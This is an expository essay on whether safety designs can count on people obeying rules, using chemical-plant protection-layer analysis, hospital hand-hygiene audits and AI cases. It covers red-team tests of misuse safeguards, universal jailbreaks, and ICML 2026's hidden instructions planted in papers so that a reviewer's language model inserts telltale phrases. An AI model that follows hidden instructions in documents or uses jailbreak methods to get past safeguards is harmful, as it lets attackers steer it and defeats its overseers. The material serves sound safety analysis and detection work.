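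To reduce these failures, the employer could replace the policy document with a warning that appears when she pastes the file. She would no longer have to remember the policy or work out whether it applies. The warning should point to the salary columns and offer a button that replaces the names in every tab, then show her the result. It should also be rare. Cranor cautions that frequent warnings about minor hazards can lead people to ignore warnings about severe ones. The same risk applies to programmers who approve commands all day in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Even a prominent warning can make a hazard seem minor if it has a "continue" button. One participant in a study of phishing warnings reasoned that "it couldn't be that bad" because the browser still let him proceed.

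The second pass can change decisions made in the first. Suppose the employer had rejected a filter because it caught only 70% of secrets, and a seeded test then shows that employees hold back only 50%. The filter now looks good by comparison. Using both would let 15% of secrets through, if the filter catches as large a share of the secrets that people miss as of the others. That assumption may be optimistic, because an obscure code name is hard for both people and the filter to recognize.

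Cranor presents the framework as a checklist whose usefulness still needed validation. The employer can use it to decide where to look for failures but not to estimate how common each one is, so it works best alongside tests on real users.

### What technical limits cost

Most technical limits also depend partly on people not bypassing them. Factory workers sometimes disable machine guards, and ISO's draft requires designers to consider what would tempt workers to do so, such as a guard that slows production or prevents a task. An employee can get around a chatbot filter by spelling out a number in words or opening the assistant on her phone. A filter is much better at stopping slips and lapses than violations, because an employee can paste the wrong file without thinking but has to decide to evade the filter.

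Limits can also obstruct legitimate work. *Permission Denied* (2026) measured this for AI coding agents working under security policies. Under a strict policy derived from NIST, the US standards agency, the median cost of a run roughly tripled on two tasks the study sampled closely, even when the agents succeeded. Failed runs cost about as much as successful ones. Across a wider set of tasks, those where the policy broke the standard solution cost 2.59 times as much as usual on average, compared with 1.14 times for those where the standard solution still worked. Before imposing a limit, an employer could similarly check which jobs staff would no longer be able to do in the usual way.

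An employee who can't do her job in the usual way may do it with other tools. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) cites a 2025 survey of 48,000 people in which 44% of employees admitted using AI in ways that broke their organisation's policies. Among employees who used AI regularly, 70% used free public tools and 42% used tools from their employer. Many may never have had an approved tool, so these figures don't show that restrictions drove employees to public ones.

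Interviews in *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* (2025) come closer to showing a cause. The participants were blind and low-vision software professionals, some of whom worked at companies that banned generative AI. Three used it on their personal laptops instead. One said they would be slower and less productive without it, and another said they couldn't press a series of buttons to find a chat message while people in a meeting waited for them. A participant who sometimes supervised colleagues had deliberately ignored such use, and expected to keep doing so if people used AI responsibly.

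The employer's filter doesn't work on a personal laptop, and the employer can't see what staff do there. *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026) raises the same concern about critical infrastructure, where personal accounts and consumer tools make AI use harder to audit. A stricter filter can even lead to more leaks. Suppose a strict filter catches 90% of the secrets that pass through it but drives a third of chatbot use onto private devices, while a milder one catches 70% but drives away only 5%. If secrets are spread evenly across all chatbot use, 40% leak under the strict filter and about 34% under the milder one.

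For some hazards, no adequate technical limit exists. A developer can't filter what people do with a model they have downloaded, whatever its licence says, and no classifier can reliably tell a security firm's test email from a thief's. The engineering tradition is also less useful against people who intend harm. ISO's draft excludes illegal misuse from the risk assessment, except for cyber threats that affect safety, and Cranor suggests that other methods may be better for dealing with attackers.

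### A rule as the last layer

Supporters of this view can accept most of these objections. They would let a rule stay as the last layer of protection, after design and safeguards have reduced the risk as far as possible, but never as the only layer. Under ISO's draft, a designer hasn't reduced risk adequately until users know about the dangers that remain. As for blocked work, ISO says protective measures should be easy to use and shouldn't hinder the machine's intended use, and CDC says the most effective engineering controls don't make work more difficult. By that standard, a filter that drives staff to their phones is badly designed, and the employer should have supplied a good approved assistant before blocking the others.

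This answer is convincing for the accountant, whose employer has several better options than a ban, but less so where no other layer exists. "Never the only one" is also stricter than the safety engineers' own guidance. CDC accepts protective equipment when it is the only control available, and ISO's ban on substituting training for better measures applies only where those measures are practicable. A developer who wants to rely on a licence can say that nothing else is practicable.

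That developer still has one more option in the hierarchy, elimination. It could keep the model on its own servers or not release it at all. Either choice would remove the hazard of misuse on private computers, but also the benefit to everyone who would have used the downloaded model harmlessly. Whether the loss is worth it depends partly on how many people would respect the licence. ISO's draft describes such measures as relatively unreliable but doesn't specify how unreliable they are.

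## The case for counting compliance only at its measured rate

When chemical engineers estimate how often a tank will overflow, they assign a failure rate, which they have to justify, to the people who are supposed to prevent it. They usually assume that a trained operator responding to an alarm will fail one time in ten. Likewise, the accountant's employer could count her compliance with the ban on pasting secrets as part of its protection, but only at the rate its staff have complied in practice.

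### Layer of protection analysis

The engineers' method is called layer of protection analysis, or LOPA. Chemical companies developed it in the 1990s, and engineers have probably carried out several million LOPAs, according to *Key Issues after 30 Years of Implementing LOPA* (Bridges, Dowell and Massello, 2026). Bridges and Dowell were the main writers of the first LOPA textbook, published in 2001.

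An analyst considers one accident at a time. She estimates how often a possible cause occurs, multiplies that by the chance that each protection layer then fails, and compares the result with the frequency her company tolerates. Purdue University's *Layer of Protection Analysis (LOPA) Participant Training* gives an example in which a control system fails once in ten years. The operator who should respond fails one time in ten, and so do the check valves, which stop fluid from flowing backwards. The accident should therefore happen 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001 times a year, or once in 1,000 years. The company tolerates it only once in 10,000 years, so it needs another layer that fails no more than one time in ten.

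Multiplying like this is valid only if the layers fail independently, so the method has strict rules about what counts as a layer. *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, Britain's official guidance after the 2005 Buncefield fuel depot explosion, requires each layer to be effective, independent and auditable. An effective layer detects the danger, determines what to do and does it in time. An alarm alone doesn't qualify, because somebody still has to hear it and close a valve. An auditable layer is one the company can keep checking.

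Independent layers share no parts, including people, with each other or with the initial fault. If an operator forgets to stop filling a tank, the analyst can't assume that the same operator will respond correctly to the alarm, because the fatigue or distraction that caused the first error probably persists. Bridges and colleagues also don't let analysts count the same work team twice in one accident.

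Many claims about operators fail these tests. Colin Chambers of Britain's Health and Safety Laboratory helped assess the fuel industry's analyses after Buncefield. In *HSE Experience of Incorporating Human Reliability into LOPA and SIL Analysis* (Chambers, 2016), he explained that HSE would not accept an operator as an independent layer if the operator relied on the ordinary control system's sensor, used a valve belonging to another layer, or had other demands on their time. Few users of AI would pass the last test, and a programmer who approves a coding agent's commands while writing his own code would fail it.

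### What a trained person is worth

One in ten is a standard failure rate for an operator's response to an alarm. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers describes it as typical if the action is simple and well documented. Purdue University's training also requires a constantly staffed alarm, a procedure, and about 20 minutes to act. The British guidance allows no failure rate lower than one in ten for alarms that come through the ordinary control system.

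Companies can check the figure with drills. *Human Response IPLs and Human Error Prevention IPLs (beyond administrative controls)* (Bridges, Dowell and Massello, 2026) describes research in which three companies did this. (IPL stands for "independent protection layer.") A supervisor or engineer handed a randomly chosen operator a card describing an alarm, then timed the response. Across 98 drills on 12 alarms, every operator responded correctly in time.

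The companies still counted the operators as failing one time in ten, the best figure LOPA allows for a human response. That caution is reasonable. The drills didn't test whether operators would notice a real alarm, and Bridges and colleagues suggest doubling the observed error rate to allow for the stress of a real event. Doubling an observed rate of zero still gives zero, so an analyst needs to know how high the true rate could be when no failures have been observed. Some of the alarms had only five drills, and an operator who fails one time in ten would pass five in a row 59% of the time.

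Training and procedures get much less credit. Purdue University tells analysts not to count training as a layer. Bridges and colleagues report that some organisations claim the one-in-ten figure because they have a procedure and a training programme. They reject that claim unless the organisation has validated how people respond. *Use of Procedural Based Controls in Layer of Protection Analysis* (2008) objects that procedures are often the only controls available when a plant starts up or shuts down, and offers a checklist for deciding which ones should get credit.

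The strict rule prevents double counting. Training makes errors rarer, so an analyst who uses a realistic error rate has already included its effect, and would count it twice by adding training as a separate layer. Similarly, a sign may deter someone from entering a danger zone but can't detect or stop anyone who does. A company's ban on pasting secrets can reduce how often people paste them, but something else has to catch the cases that still happen.

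Relief valves, which open to release pressure before a vessel bursts, are the best example of counting compliance at its measured rate. Maintenance staff can isolate a relief valve by closing a second valve next to it, called a block valve. This makes the relief valve useless, so plants seal and tag the block valve to show that it must stay open. When several companies checked, they found these tagged valves wrongly closed about 1% to 4% of the time. The relief valves failed only 0.1% to 2% of the time, so people ignoring or forgetting the tag could be the bigger problem.

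The committee writing the industry's guidebook responded by treating the whole arrangement as failing one time in ten. A plant can claim a lower failure rate if an independent audit finds block valves wrongly closed less than 0.5% of the time, or if it installs something more reliable than a tag. One option is a captive key, which workers can't remove to operate one valve until another is in the right position. Bridges and colleagues estimate that it fails one time in 100 and is priced at $500 to $1,000. This approach favours devices over instructions, as the hierarchy of controls does, but the plant also learns how much better the device is and what evidence would make the tag acceptable.

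### The arithmetic of crossings

The British guidance calculates how often a human error starts an accident by multiplying the number of times people do the task each year by the chance of an error each time. With the other layers included, the formula is:

**Expected harmful events = N × q × s**

*N* is the number of occasions on which someone could cross the limit, *q* is the crossing rate, and *s* is the chance that the other layers fail after a crossing. Here *q* is one minus the compliance rate per occasion, but it has to be a rate per person if *N* counts people instead.

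Suppose the accountant's company has 500 employees who each use a chatbot 200 times a year, and they paste in a secret once in every 200 uses. That makes 100,000 uses and 500 pasted secrets a year. If a filter misses 30% of the secrets, the company should expect 500 × 0.3 = 150 leaks a year, even though employees comply in 99.5% of uses.

Published tables are an unreliable source for *q* because they disagree. In Purdue University's typical figures, a person who could make a certain error every day makes it about once a year, or roughly 0.3% of the time. Bridges and colleagues put the lowest achievable rate for most procedures at about one mistake in 100 steps. The two figures don't describe exactly the same thing, but a company that used the wrong one could easily be off by a factor of three.

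Sometimes a company needs to know the chance that anybody crosses the limit at all. If each occasion has the same crossing rate and they are independent, that chance is:

**1 − (1 − q)^N**

If people respect a limit 99.9% of the time, the chance that they cross it at least once in 1,000 occasions is 63%. To bring that chance below 5%, they would have to respect the limit on all but about one occasion in 20,000.

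Which of these numbers matters depends on the harm. When each crossing does a little damage and the damage adds up, the average rate matters. If the accountant's company halves its average crossing rate, it halves its leaks, and it matters little whether the improvement comes from 50 careless employees or 250 slightly forgetful ones.

When one crossing can do irreversible harm, the average crossing rate can be very misleading. Suppose 10,000 of a chatbot's users cross a limit on dangerous chemistry each year, nearly all of them from curiosity, but ten because they are trying to poison someone. If a clearer warning persuaded half of the curious users to stop, the average crossing rate would fall by almost half, but the danger would hardly change. For this kind of harm, the developer has to estimate *q* and *s* for the rare people who could do it.

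### When rule-breakers are better at beating the filter

The people who break a rule are often the most able to get past the next safeguard. Suppose a chatbot has 1,000,000 users, and 1,000 of them break a rule by asking for help with fraud, once each. The developer has tested its filter by asking average users to type forbidden requests, and the filter stopped 99% of those requests. If the developer assumes the filter works equally well on everybody, the developer will predict 1,000 × 0.01 = 10 breaches.

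But people who break the rule deliberately also try harder to disguise what they want, and the filter stops only 80% of them. The true figure is 1,000 × 0.2 = 200 breaches, 20 times the prediction. The formula is still correct, but the developer should have measured *s*, the filter's failure rate, on people who had already decided to break the rule.

The same mistake is possible when nobody means any harm. The earlier estimate that 15% of secrets would get past both the accountant's colleagues and the filter depends on the filter catching 70% of the secrets people miss. If it catches only 40% of those, 30% of all secrets get out.

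Primatech's *Qualifying Safeguards as IPLs for LOPA* recommends that chemical plants count only one of two safeguards that can fail from the same cause. In the example above, a developer who counted the rule against fraud but not the filter would predict 1,000 breaches. This is five times too many, but it is safer than predicting ten. Testing the filter on determined rule-breakers would give a better estimate than either.

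Layers can also get worse together. Bridges and colleagues point out that a plant's failure rates all depend on the same management, so errors in the estimates are likely to go in the same direction rather than cancel out. An employer that neglects its training may well neglect its filter too.

### A rule for the margin

The formula also shows how much compliance a design needs. If *T* is the number of harmful events a company will tolerate in a year, the highest acceptable crossing rate is:

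**T / (N × s)**

Suppose the accountant's company will tolerate 20 leaks a year. With 100,000 occasions a year and a filter that misses 30% of secrets, employees can cross the limit at most 20 / (100,000 × 0.3) of the time, or once in 1,500 occasions. They currently cross it once in 200. The company could try to make crossings seven and a half times rarer, or it could find a filter that catches 96% of the secrets employees paste. It could also reduce the number of occasions, for example by giving the chatbot payroll files without names.

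The company should compare this limit with the upper bound of its measured crossing rate, meaning the highest rate still plausible given the size of the test. If a test covers 1,000 occasions and finds no crossings, the true rate could still be about one in 330, so the company couldn't yet claim to have met a limit of one in 1,500.

The rule can be quite permissive for small harms. If *T* / (*N* × *s*) is one or more, the design would be acceptable even if everybody crossed the limit on every occasion, so the company doesn't need to rely on compliance.

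The requirement to measure compliance can be impossible to satisfy for grave harms. If a developer will tolerate one catastrophe in 100 years, has 1,000,000 users, and has safeguards that fail against 20% of the people who try to cause one, the highest acceptable crossing rate is 0.01 / (1,000,000 × 0.2), or one user in 20 million per year. With only a million users, even a year without any attempts would not establish such a low rate. Bridges and colleagues consider any calculated risk below one in 10,000 a year meaningless, because there is too little experience to check it against. In such cases, someone who counts compliance only at its measured rate has to give it almost no credit, and so agrees with the engineers who design as if the rule will be broken.

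### A safety case for misuse

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, May 2025) applies this approach to deliberate misuse of an AI assistant. It describes how a hypothetical developer, whose model could help a novice cause large-scale harm, could argue that its safeguards keep the risk below a set threshold. The novice has little relevant experience and less than $30,000, and an "attempt" means spending more than two weeks trying to cause the harm.

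The developer first estimates the risk without the AI. Experts judge how many people make an attempt each year, how long they keep trying, how likely they are to succeed in that time, and how much damage a success does. Multiplying the number of attempts by the average chance of success and the damage per success gives the expected damage per year.

Next, the developer repeats the calculation for the AI with no safeguards. The AI makes people more likely to succeed in the same amount of time. Experts estimate the size of this increase from tests of what the AI can do.

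Then the developer adds the safeguards and hires a *red team*, a group of people paid to get past them. It records how long each member takes to get answers to a set of harmful requests. In the model, a real attacker makes the same requests as before, in the same order, but loses time on each one.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that ten people a year make an attempt and each gives up after 60 days. Without AI, each has a 2% chance of success. With an unguarded assistant, they get one useful answer a day, and 60 answers raise the chance to 10%. If safeguards add half a day to each answer, they get only 40 answers before they give up, which raises the chance to 5%. The expected number of successes is 0.2 a year without AI, 1 with the unguarded assistant and 0.5 with the safeguarded one. The safeguarded assistant adds 0.3 successes a year, and the developer compares the damage from those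 with its threshold. Clymer and colleagues call this part of the argument the *uplift model*.

The model treats bans as lost time. During the main test, the developer tells red team members when they would have lost an account and adds time to their score. It doesn't actually ban them, because constant bans would leave them less time to look for weaknesses. A separate team measures how long it takes to get around the identity checks and open a new account. If bans delayed each of the ten attackers by another 12 days, they would get only 32 answers in their 60 days.

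The model keeps the number of attempts at ten throughout, so safeguards and bans make each attempt less likely to succeed but don't deter anyone from trying. This probably understates the safeguards' benefit somewhat, since the prospect of being reported to the police would put some people off. But a capable assistant might also tempt more people to try, and the model leaves out that effect unless the experts start with a high enough number.

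In terms of the earlier formula, the number of attempts corresponds to *N* × *q*, and the chance of success to *s*. The developer measures the strength of its safeguards on people who are trying hard to beat them, which avoids the mistake in the fraud example. Clymer and colleagues also want the red team to be more skilled than the novices, to have no shares in the company, and to be free to start with the easiest requests. But most of the other inputs are guesses:

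| Input | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Number of attempts a year | Expert judgement |
| Time people spend on an attempt | Expert judgement |
| Damage from a success | Expert judgement |
| Chance of success without AI | Expert judgement |
| Chance of success with unguarded AI | Expert judgement, based on tests of the model |
| Time needed to get past the safeguards | Red-team tests, extended by a fitted curve |
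| Time lost to bans | Red-team tests, plus expert judgement about illegal methods the team can't try |

If the experts' estimate of the number of attempts is ten times too low, the estimated risk will be too. Clymer and colleagues call their model a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters" and accept that some of its assumptions are false. They argue that a developer can compensate by choosing cautious values, and that an uncertain model is generally more useful than none. That seems right if the developer publishes its guesses so that outsiders can dispute them. But cautious values could burden the developer with unnecessary safeguards if they make the model constantly overestimate the danger.

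### Drift, adaptation and false confidence

A measured rate describes how people behaved during the measurement, and their behaviour can change a lot. Bridges and colleagues estimate that someone who works more than 17 hours a day or 80 hours a week makes errors at 20 times the normal rate, and that poor or no training multiplies the normal rate by ten. An accounting firm that measured how often its staff crossed limits in a quiet month shouldn't rely on that rate at the end of the tax year.

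The number of occasions can also change. The British guidance warns that a depot may start filling its tanks more often for commercial reasons without anybody noticing that this undermines the safety analysis. An update that lets a chatbot read whole folders could suddenly undermine an employer's estimate in the same way. Bridges and colleagues suggest auditing a human layer after a year and then every five years, which is far too rarely for software that changes every few months. It would be better to repeat the test after any major change to the assistant or the work people do with it.

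Adversaries are a harder problem because they look for whatever the last test missed. In the fraud example, the filter stopped 80% of deliberate violators. If one of them finds a way around it and posts the method online, all 1,000 might get through the next week. A published jailbreak can make a filter fail almost everywhere at once, whereas no single operator's error makes every relief valve in the country fail together.

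Clymer and colleagues deal with this by having the developer keep testing after release and fix any dangerous weakness within a month. They simulated the sudden appearance of a *universal jailbreak*, a method that makes the model answer any request as if it had no safeguards. With their example numbers, the risk took three months to exceed the threshold because novices still needed time to complete their attempts, so the developer could patch the weakness or restrict access in time. A month would be too slow for a harm that takes only a few days to carry out, and Clymer and colleagues leave that case unsolved.

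The most damaging objection is that people trust numbers more than they should. Bridges and colleagues, who have more reason than most to defend LOPA, say that any figure in such a calculation is typically uncertain by a factor of ten in either direction. They draw a comparison with nuclear power, where operators seeking a licence calculated that a reactor would melt down once in a million years of operation. By the time of their comparison, the world's reactors had run for about 9,000 years in total, with five publicly known meltdowns and, by their count, three more that governments kept quiet. The five public meltdowns alone are more than 500 times the predicted rate. The comparison is rough because it lumps together reactors of very different designs, including Chernobyl's, but only a very large correction would bring the observed rate down to the predicted one.

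Estimates are also easy to manipulate. Bridges and colleagues have watched analysts "cook" a result that was too high by adding favourable factors, such as a low chance that anyone would be nearby, until it met the target. Chambers found optimistic claims about human reliability in particular, and warned that working on the estimate can distract engineers from finding barriers against the errors they have identified. A developer under pressure to release a model could make similarly favourable assumptions about the number of attempts or the time people are willing to spend.

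Bridges and colleagues advise engineers to believe the comparison between one way of reducing a risk and another, not the numbers themselves. An employer may not know whether to expect 50 leaks a year or 500, but it can still learn that a better filter would prevent more of them than another training course. The comparison still requires some evidence about what people do, which the chemical industry often lacks after 30 years of layer of protection analysis. Most of the companies that Bridges and colleagues deal with test their equipment but have no programme for testing how people respond to critical alarms.

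## How to measure whether people comply

A company that wants to count compliance toward its safety margin needs to know how often people cross the limits, and the rate it measures depends heavily on how it observes them. At a large hospital in Taipei in 2010 and 2011, staff who audited their own wards recorded that colleagues cleaned their hands on 94.1% of the occasions that called for it. Medical students who watched in secret recorded 44.1%, which means the rate of missed cleanings was more than nine times as high as the staff audits showed.

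A company can measure compliance with a limit on AI in at least six ways, most of which overstate it. Hospitals are a useful example because they have measured compliance with one simple rule in many ways.

| Method | What it records | How it usually errs |
|---|---|---|
| Self-report survey | What people say they did | Too few crossings, because people hide some and don't notice others |
| Survey that hides individual answers | The same, with chance mixed into each answer | Fewer hidden crossings, but a much less precise estimate |
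| Usage log | What people do on one system | Too few crossings if people can go elsewhere |
| Open observation | What people do in front of an observer | Too few crossings, because people behave better |
| Seeded test | What people do with a planted trap | Too few crossings if the trap misses some |
| Enforcement count | Penalties | Far too few crossings, and often no total to divide by, as with Anthropic's account bans |

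### Asking people

Surveys can cover conduct that no company software records, such as what an employee types into a chatbot on her own phone. But people have reasons to hide violations, and they can't report the ones they didn't notice. The accountant who forgot the second tab would honestly answer that she has never pasted a salary into a chatbot. In medicine, *Compliance and Performance of Hand Hygiene in Dutch General Practice Offices* found that electronic dispensers recorded lower compliance than staff had reported.

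*Randomised response* is a way to ask a question without learning any one person's answer. Suppose an employer asks 1,000 employees whether they have pasted a secret into a chatbot this year. Each of them tosses a coin in private. Those who get heads say yes whatever the truth is, and those who get tails answer honestly. A yes no longer incriminates anybody, because it may have come from the coin. If 65% say yes, about 50 percentage points come from the people who got heads. The other 15 points come from the half who answered honestly, so 15 / 50 = 30% of them have pasted a secret. With a fair coin, the general formula is:

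**True rate = 2 × (share who say yes) − 1**

This privacy makes the estimate less precise. With 1,000 respondents, the margin of error on the 30% is about six percentage points, compared with three for a direct question. The employer would need more than four times as many respondents to match the precision of a direct question. The method is useless for rare crossings. If only 1% of employees had pasted a secret, 50.5% would say yes, and the employer couldn't distinguish that from 50% with 1,000 respondents.

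It also fails if people don't answer the way the coin flip requires. Some respondents won't say yes to something they haven't done. If a tenth of the 1,000 said no regardless, the share of yeses would fall from 65% to 58.5%, and the estimate would fall from 30% to 17%.

### Watching people

*Compliance of Health Care Workers with Hand Hygiene Practices* (Pan, Tien and colleagues, 2013) compared three groups of observers in Taipei. For a year, they recorded whether staff cleaned their hands at the moments the World Health Organization recommends, such as before touching a patient. Eleven infection control nurses wore badges and visited the wards openly. On each ward, a doctor and a nurse audited their own colleagues. Nine medical students observed during ward rounds that were part of their training, and the staff didn't know the students were counting. The infection control nurses recorded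 74.4% compliance. Compared with the students' figure, the infection control nurses overstated compliance by 30 percentage points, and the staff auditing their colleagues overstated it by 50.

Part of the gap comes from the mix of professions observed. Doctors made up 72% of the students' observations but only 21% of the infection control nurses', and both groups found that doctors complied less than nurses. But the students recorded lower compliance within every profession, so the mix can't explain the whole gap. The students also seem to have been more accurate observers. They scored 100 out of 100 on a test of observing hand hygiene, while the infection control nurses averaged 70 and the ward staff 72. Over the year, the infection control nurses recorded a significant improvement in compliance, yet the hospital's consumption of soap and hand rub hardly changed.

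Observers can change what people do even if they hide their purpose. *Comparing human to electronic observers to monitor hand hygiene compliance* (Casaroto, Generoso and colleagues, 2022) describes a study in two rooms of an intensive care unit in São Paulo, fitted with infrared cameras and dispensers that recorded each use. Two doctors, in uniform but off clinical duty, watched for up to 15 minutes a day. If anyone asked, they said they were looking for problems to correct. They counted 64.7% compliance, and the electronic system recorded 70.6% over the same periods. With no observer there, the system recorded 40.3% across more than 26,000 occasions. The two electronic figures are the fairest to compare because the same equipment produced both, and they differ by about 30 percentage points.

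Other hospitals have found gaps at least as large. Casaroto and colleagues cite an American project from 2009 in which hospitals reported 85% compliance by direct observation and 48% by more accurate methods. *Updates and future directions regarding hand hygiene in the healthcare setting* cites a study in which direct observation gave a compliance rate three times as high as automated monitoring did. American guidance from 2022, *Strategies to prevent healthcare-associated infections through hand hygiene*, therefore advises hospitals not to use open observation to measure how often staff clean their hands in routine care, but still recommends it for correcting mistakes on the spot. Secret observation can also be inaccurate, because staff sometimes recognise the observers, and the observers may watch some shifts or areas more than others.

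The size of the effect may differ for AI. According to *Updates and future directions*, it depends on how many opportunities observers have, how low compliance was to begin with and how easy it is to comply. All three factors could well apply to a programmer who approves a coding agent's commands. He decides on many commands a day, may skim most of them, and can read more carefully while his manager is watching.

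Usage logs don't require an observer in the room, but they cover only one system. The dispensers in São Paulo didn't register hand-washing at the sinks, so that log missed some compliance. An employer's chatbot log misses violations instead, such as secrets that staff paste into chatbots on their own phones. Logs can also be unreliable. Casaroto and colleagues had technical trouble with their system almost half the time during validation.

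### Correcting for a detector's mistakes

An employer with a log of 100,000 messages still has to find the ones that contain secrets, and the software it uses for this will make mistakes. The software's *sensitivity* is the share of real crossings that it flags. Its *specificity* is the share of clean occasions that it correctly leaves alone. The flagged messages are a mixture of real crossings and false alarms:

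**Observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)**

Solving this for the true rate gives:

**True rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)**

Suppose 500 of the 100,000 messages contain a secret, and the filter has a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 99%. It flags 350 of the messages with secrets, but also 995 of the 99,500 clean ones. The observed rate is 1.345%, nearly three times the true rate of 0.5%. The formula gives the true rate: (0.01345 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.70 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.00345 / 0.69 = 0.5%.

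When crossings are rare, a small error in the assumed specificity can make the corrected rate badly wrong. If the employer thought the specificity was 98.7% instead of 99%, it would estimate the rate of crossings at 0.07%, about a seventh of the real rate. A detector for rare crossings therefore needs to produce almost no false alarms. A seeded test can achieve this, because the tester chooses what to plant and can make it unmistakable. The planted item might be an invented payroll file or, as in a study of Claude Code, a dangerous command that a programmer has to approve or reject.

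### The reviewers at ICML 2026

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) ran an unusually large seeded test in 2026. Researchers who submit papers to the conference also review other people's, and many like to use language models to do so. ICML set two policies for reviewers. Policy A prohibited language models at every stage of reviewing, except for inadvertent use in tools such as spelling checkers. Policy B let reviewers use them to understand a paper and polish their own writing, but not to judge the paper. The organisers assigned Policy A only to reviewers who had chosen it or said they would accept either policy. ICML warned reviewers that if they broke their assigned policy, their own submissions could be rejected.

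The organisers then hid instructions in the reviewers' copies of the papers, where a language model would read them but a person wouldn't see them. The instructions were to include two particular phrases in the review. If both phrases appeared, the reviewer had almost certainly given the paper to a model.

Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues announced the results in March in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*. The test caught 795 reviews by 506 reviewers under Policy A, and the conference deleted those reviews. It also removed 51 people from the reviewer pool because the test had flagged more than half of each person's reviews. The conference rejected 497 papers belonging to 398 of the 506 reviewers. The other 108 weren't reviewing on behalf of a paper still under consideration. The announcement originally linked the 497 papers to all 506 reviewers, and the organisers corrected it on 26 March.

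#### Why false alarms were so unlikely

Because people's papers were at stake, the organisers needed a test that would hardly ever flag an honest reviewer. They used a method from *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews* (Rao, Kumar and colleagues, 2025). Ordinary detectors of AI text look at style. Rao and colleagues object that even a detector with a very low average error rate would repeatedly flag an innocent person who happens to write like a language model.

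Their method relies on a random draw instead. For each paper, ICML drew two phrases from a dictionary of 170,000, independently of how anybody writes. If an honest review happens to contain seven of the dictionary's phrases, the chance that both chosen phrases are among them is about (7 / 170,000)², or one in 590 million. Across 53,000 such reviews, the chance of at least one false flag, called the *family-wise error rate*, is about one in 11,000. The organisers calculated theirs as one in 10,000. Somebody also checked each flagged review by hand, in case the reviewer had noticed the hidden text and was only mentioning it.

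Rao and colleagues also needed a way to run thousands of tests at once. The standard method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error equally among the tests. Take a simpler version of the ICML test, with one phrase per paper and a permitted 5% chance of any false flag. Each review could then contain at most 0.05 × 170,000 / 53,000 = 0.16 dictionary phrases. Even one phrase would exceed that limit, so the test could never flag anybody. Rao and colleagues instead add up the dictionary phrases in each review and limit the total across all reviews to 0.05 × 170,000 = 8,500. If the total is higher, they set aside the reviews or phrases that add most to it, before looking up which phrase belongs to which paper.

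#### Why the true number is higher

The test rarely flags an honest reviewer, but it misses many who break the rule. It mainly catches reviewers who give a paper to a model and paste the answer into their review. Reviewers can avoid detection by rewriting the answer or finding the hidden text, and the technique was public for almost the whole review period. Some models also fail to follow the hidden instruction, although most followed it more than 80% of the time in the organisers' trials.

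The hidden-text test misses much of the language model use under Policy B. In an anonymous survey reported in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026), 91.5% of reviewers under that policy said they had used a language model, but the test flagged only 2.9% of their reviews. It is evidently poor at detecting help with reading or polishing, which Policy A also prohibited. Since the test's specificity is practically 100%, the correction formula reduces to the observed rate divided by the sensitivity. The number of flagged reviews is therefore a lower bound, and the true number could be many times higher.

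#### The right denominator

The announcement described the 795 reviews as about 1% of all reviews, but that total includes roughly 34,000 reviews by people under Policy B, whom the ban didn't cover. The test flagged 1.5% of the roughly 53,000 reviews under the ban. Kim and colleagues report that 63.0% of the conference's 17,886 reviewers were under the ban, which is about 11,300 people, so the test caught about 4.5% of those reviewers.

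The conference covered in Semafor's *AI conference rejects papers over AI use* rejected 2% of submissions. The 398 reviewers behind those papers made up about 0.5% of the 76,159 authors, but the article reported that about 2% of authors were caught.

#### Other measurements of the same rule

The organisers had tried to predict compliance in November 2025. *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2025) describes how they asked 500 past reviewers about the risk that people who preferred Policy B would break Policy A. Of those, 74 replied. The organisers concluded that non-compliance would be "non-negligible, but not rampant", though they advised taking the answers with a "giant grain of salt" because the question was hypothetical and honest people might be more likely to reply.

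Kim and colleagues surveyed reviewers after the conference, and 22.5% of respondents under the ban admitted using a language model. The survey excluded reviewers the conference had already caught, and including them would raise the figure to about 26%. If that is right, the hidden text exposed only about one in six rule-breakers. Respondents were more likely than other reviewers to have won a top reviewing award, but adjusting for this hardly changed the result.

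They also ran a sample of reviews through Pangram, a classifier of AI-generated text, which rated 52.2% of the reviews of papers under the ban as human-written. This figure could be wrong in either direction. For example, Pangram might flag edits made by a grammar checker, which Policy A allowed. NeurIPS, another machine learning conference, found that Pangram gave its top AI score to 273 of 969 position papers in 2026, but warned that even this score doesn't mean AI wrote the whole text.

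| Measurement | Crossings found under the ban |
|---|---|
| Statement of compliance on the review form | None, because reviewers had to tick it |
| Hidden text | 1.5% of reviews, or about 4.5% of reviewers |
| Anonymous survey | 22.5% of the reviewers who responded |
| Pangram | Up to about half of reviews |

A classifier like Pangram is more useful for comparing groups, since its errors should affect both groups roughly equally. Kim and colleagues randomly assigned some reviewers to a policy. Pangram classified 48.2% of reviews as human-written under Policy A, the ban, and 35.4% under Policy B. The ban changed behavior, even though many reviewers ignored it.

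### How many clean tests are enough

If people cross a limit at a rate of *q* per occasion, the chance of no crossings in *n* occasions is (1 − *q*)^*n*. The highest rate that leaves at least a 5% chance of no crossings is about 3 / *n*, which statisticians call the *rule of three*. After 300 occasions with no crossings, for example, the true rate could still be 1%.

To show with 95% confidence that people cross a limit less than once in 10,000 occasions, a company needs about 30,000 clean audits, meaning audits that find no crossings. If it finds a single crossing, it needs about 47,000 audits in total. If its audits detect only 70% of crossings, it needs about 43,000 clean audits.

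The audits should also cover many people. A company that audits 100 employees 300 times each will learn a lot about those 100, but it could easily miss someone in another department who breaks the rule every day.

### Testing people without telling them

Secret tests deceive people, and employees usually can't refuse to take part. The best argument for secret tests is that open ones can be badly wrong. A hospital that mistakenly believed its compliance rate was 94.1% would see little reason to improve, and its patients would bear the risk.

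Both groups of hospital researchers had ethics approval, and they limited the harm in different ways. Pan and colleagues didn't identify the staff they observed, and they reported results to the heads of wards and departments. Casaroto and colleagues didn't have to obtain consent. Their observers' cover story is harder to defend than keeping quiet, but the lie was mild and served only to compare two ways of counting.

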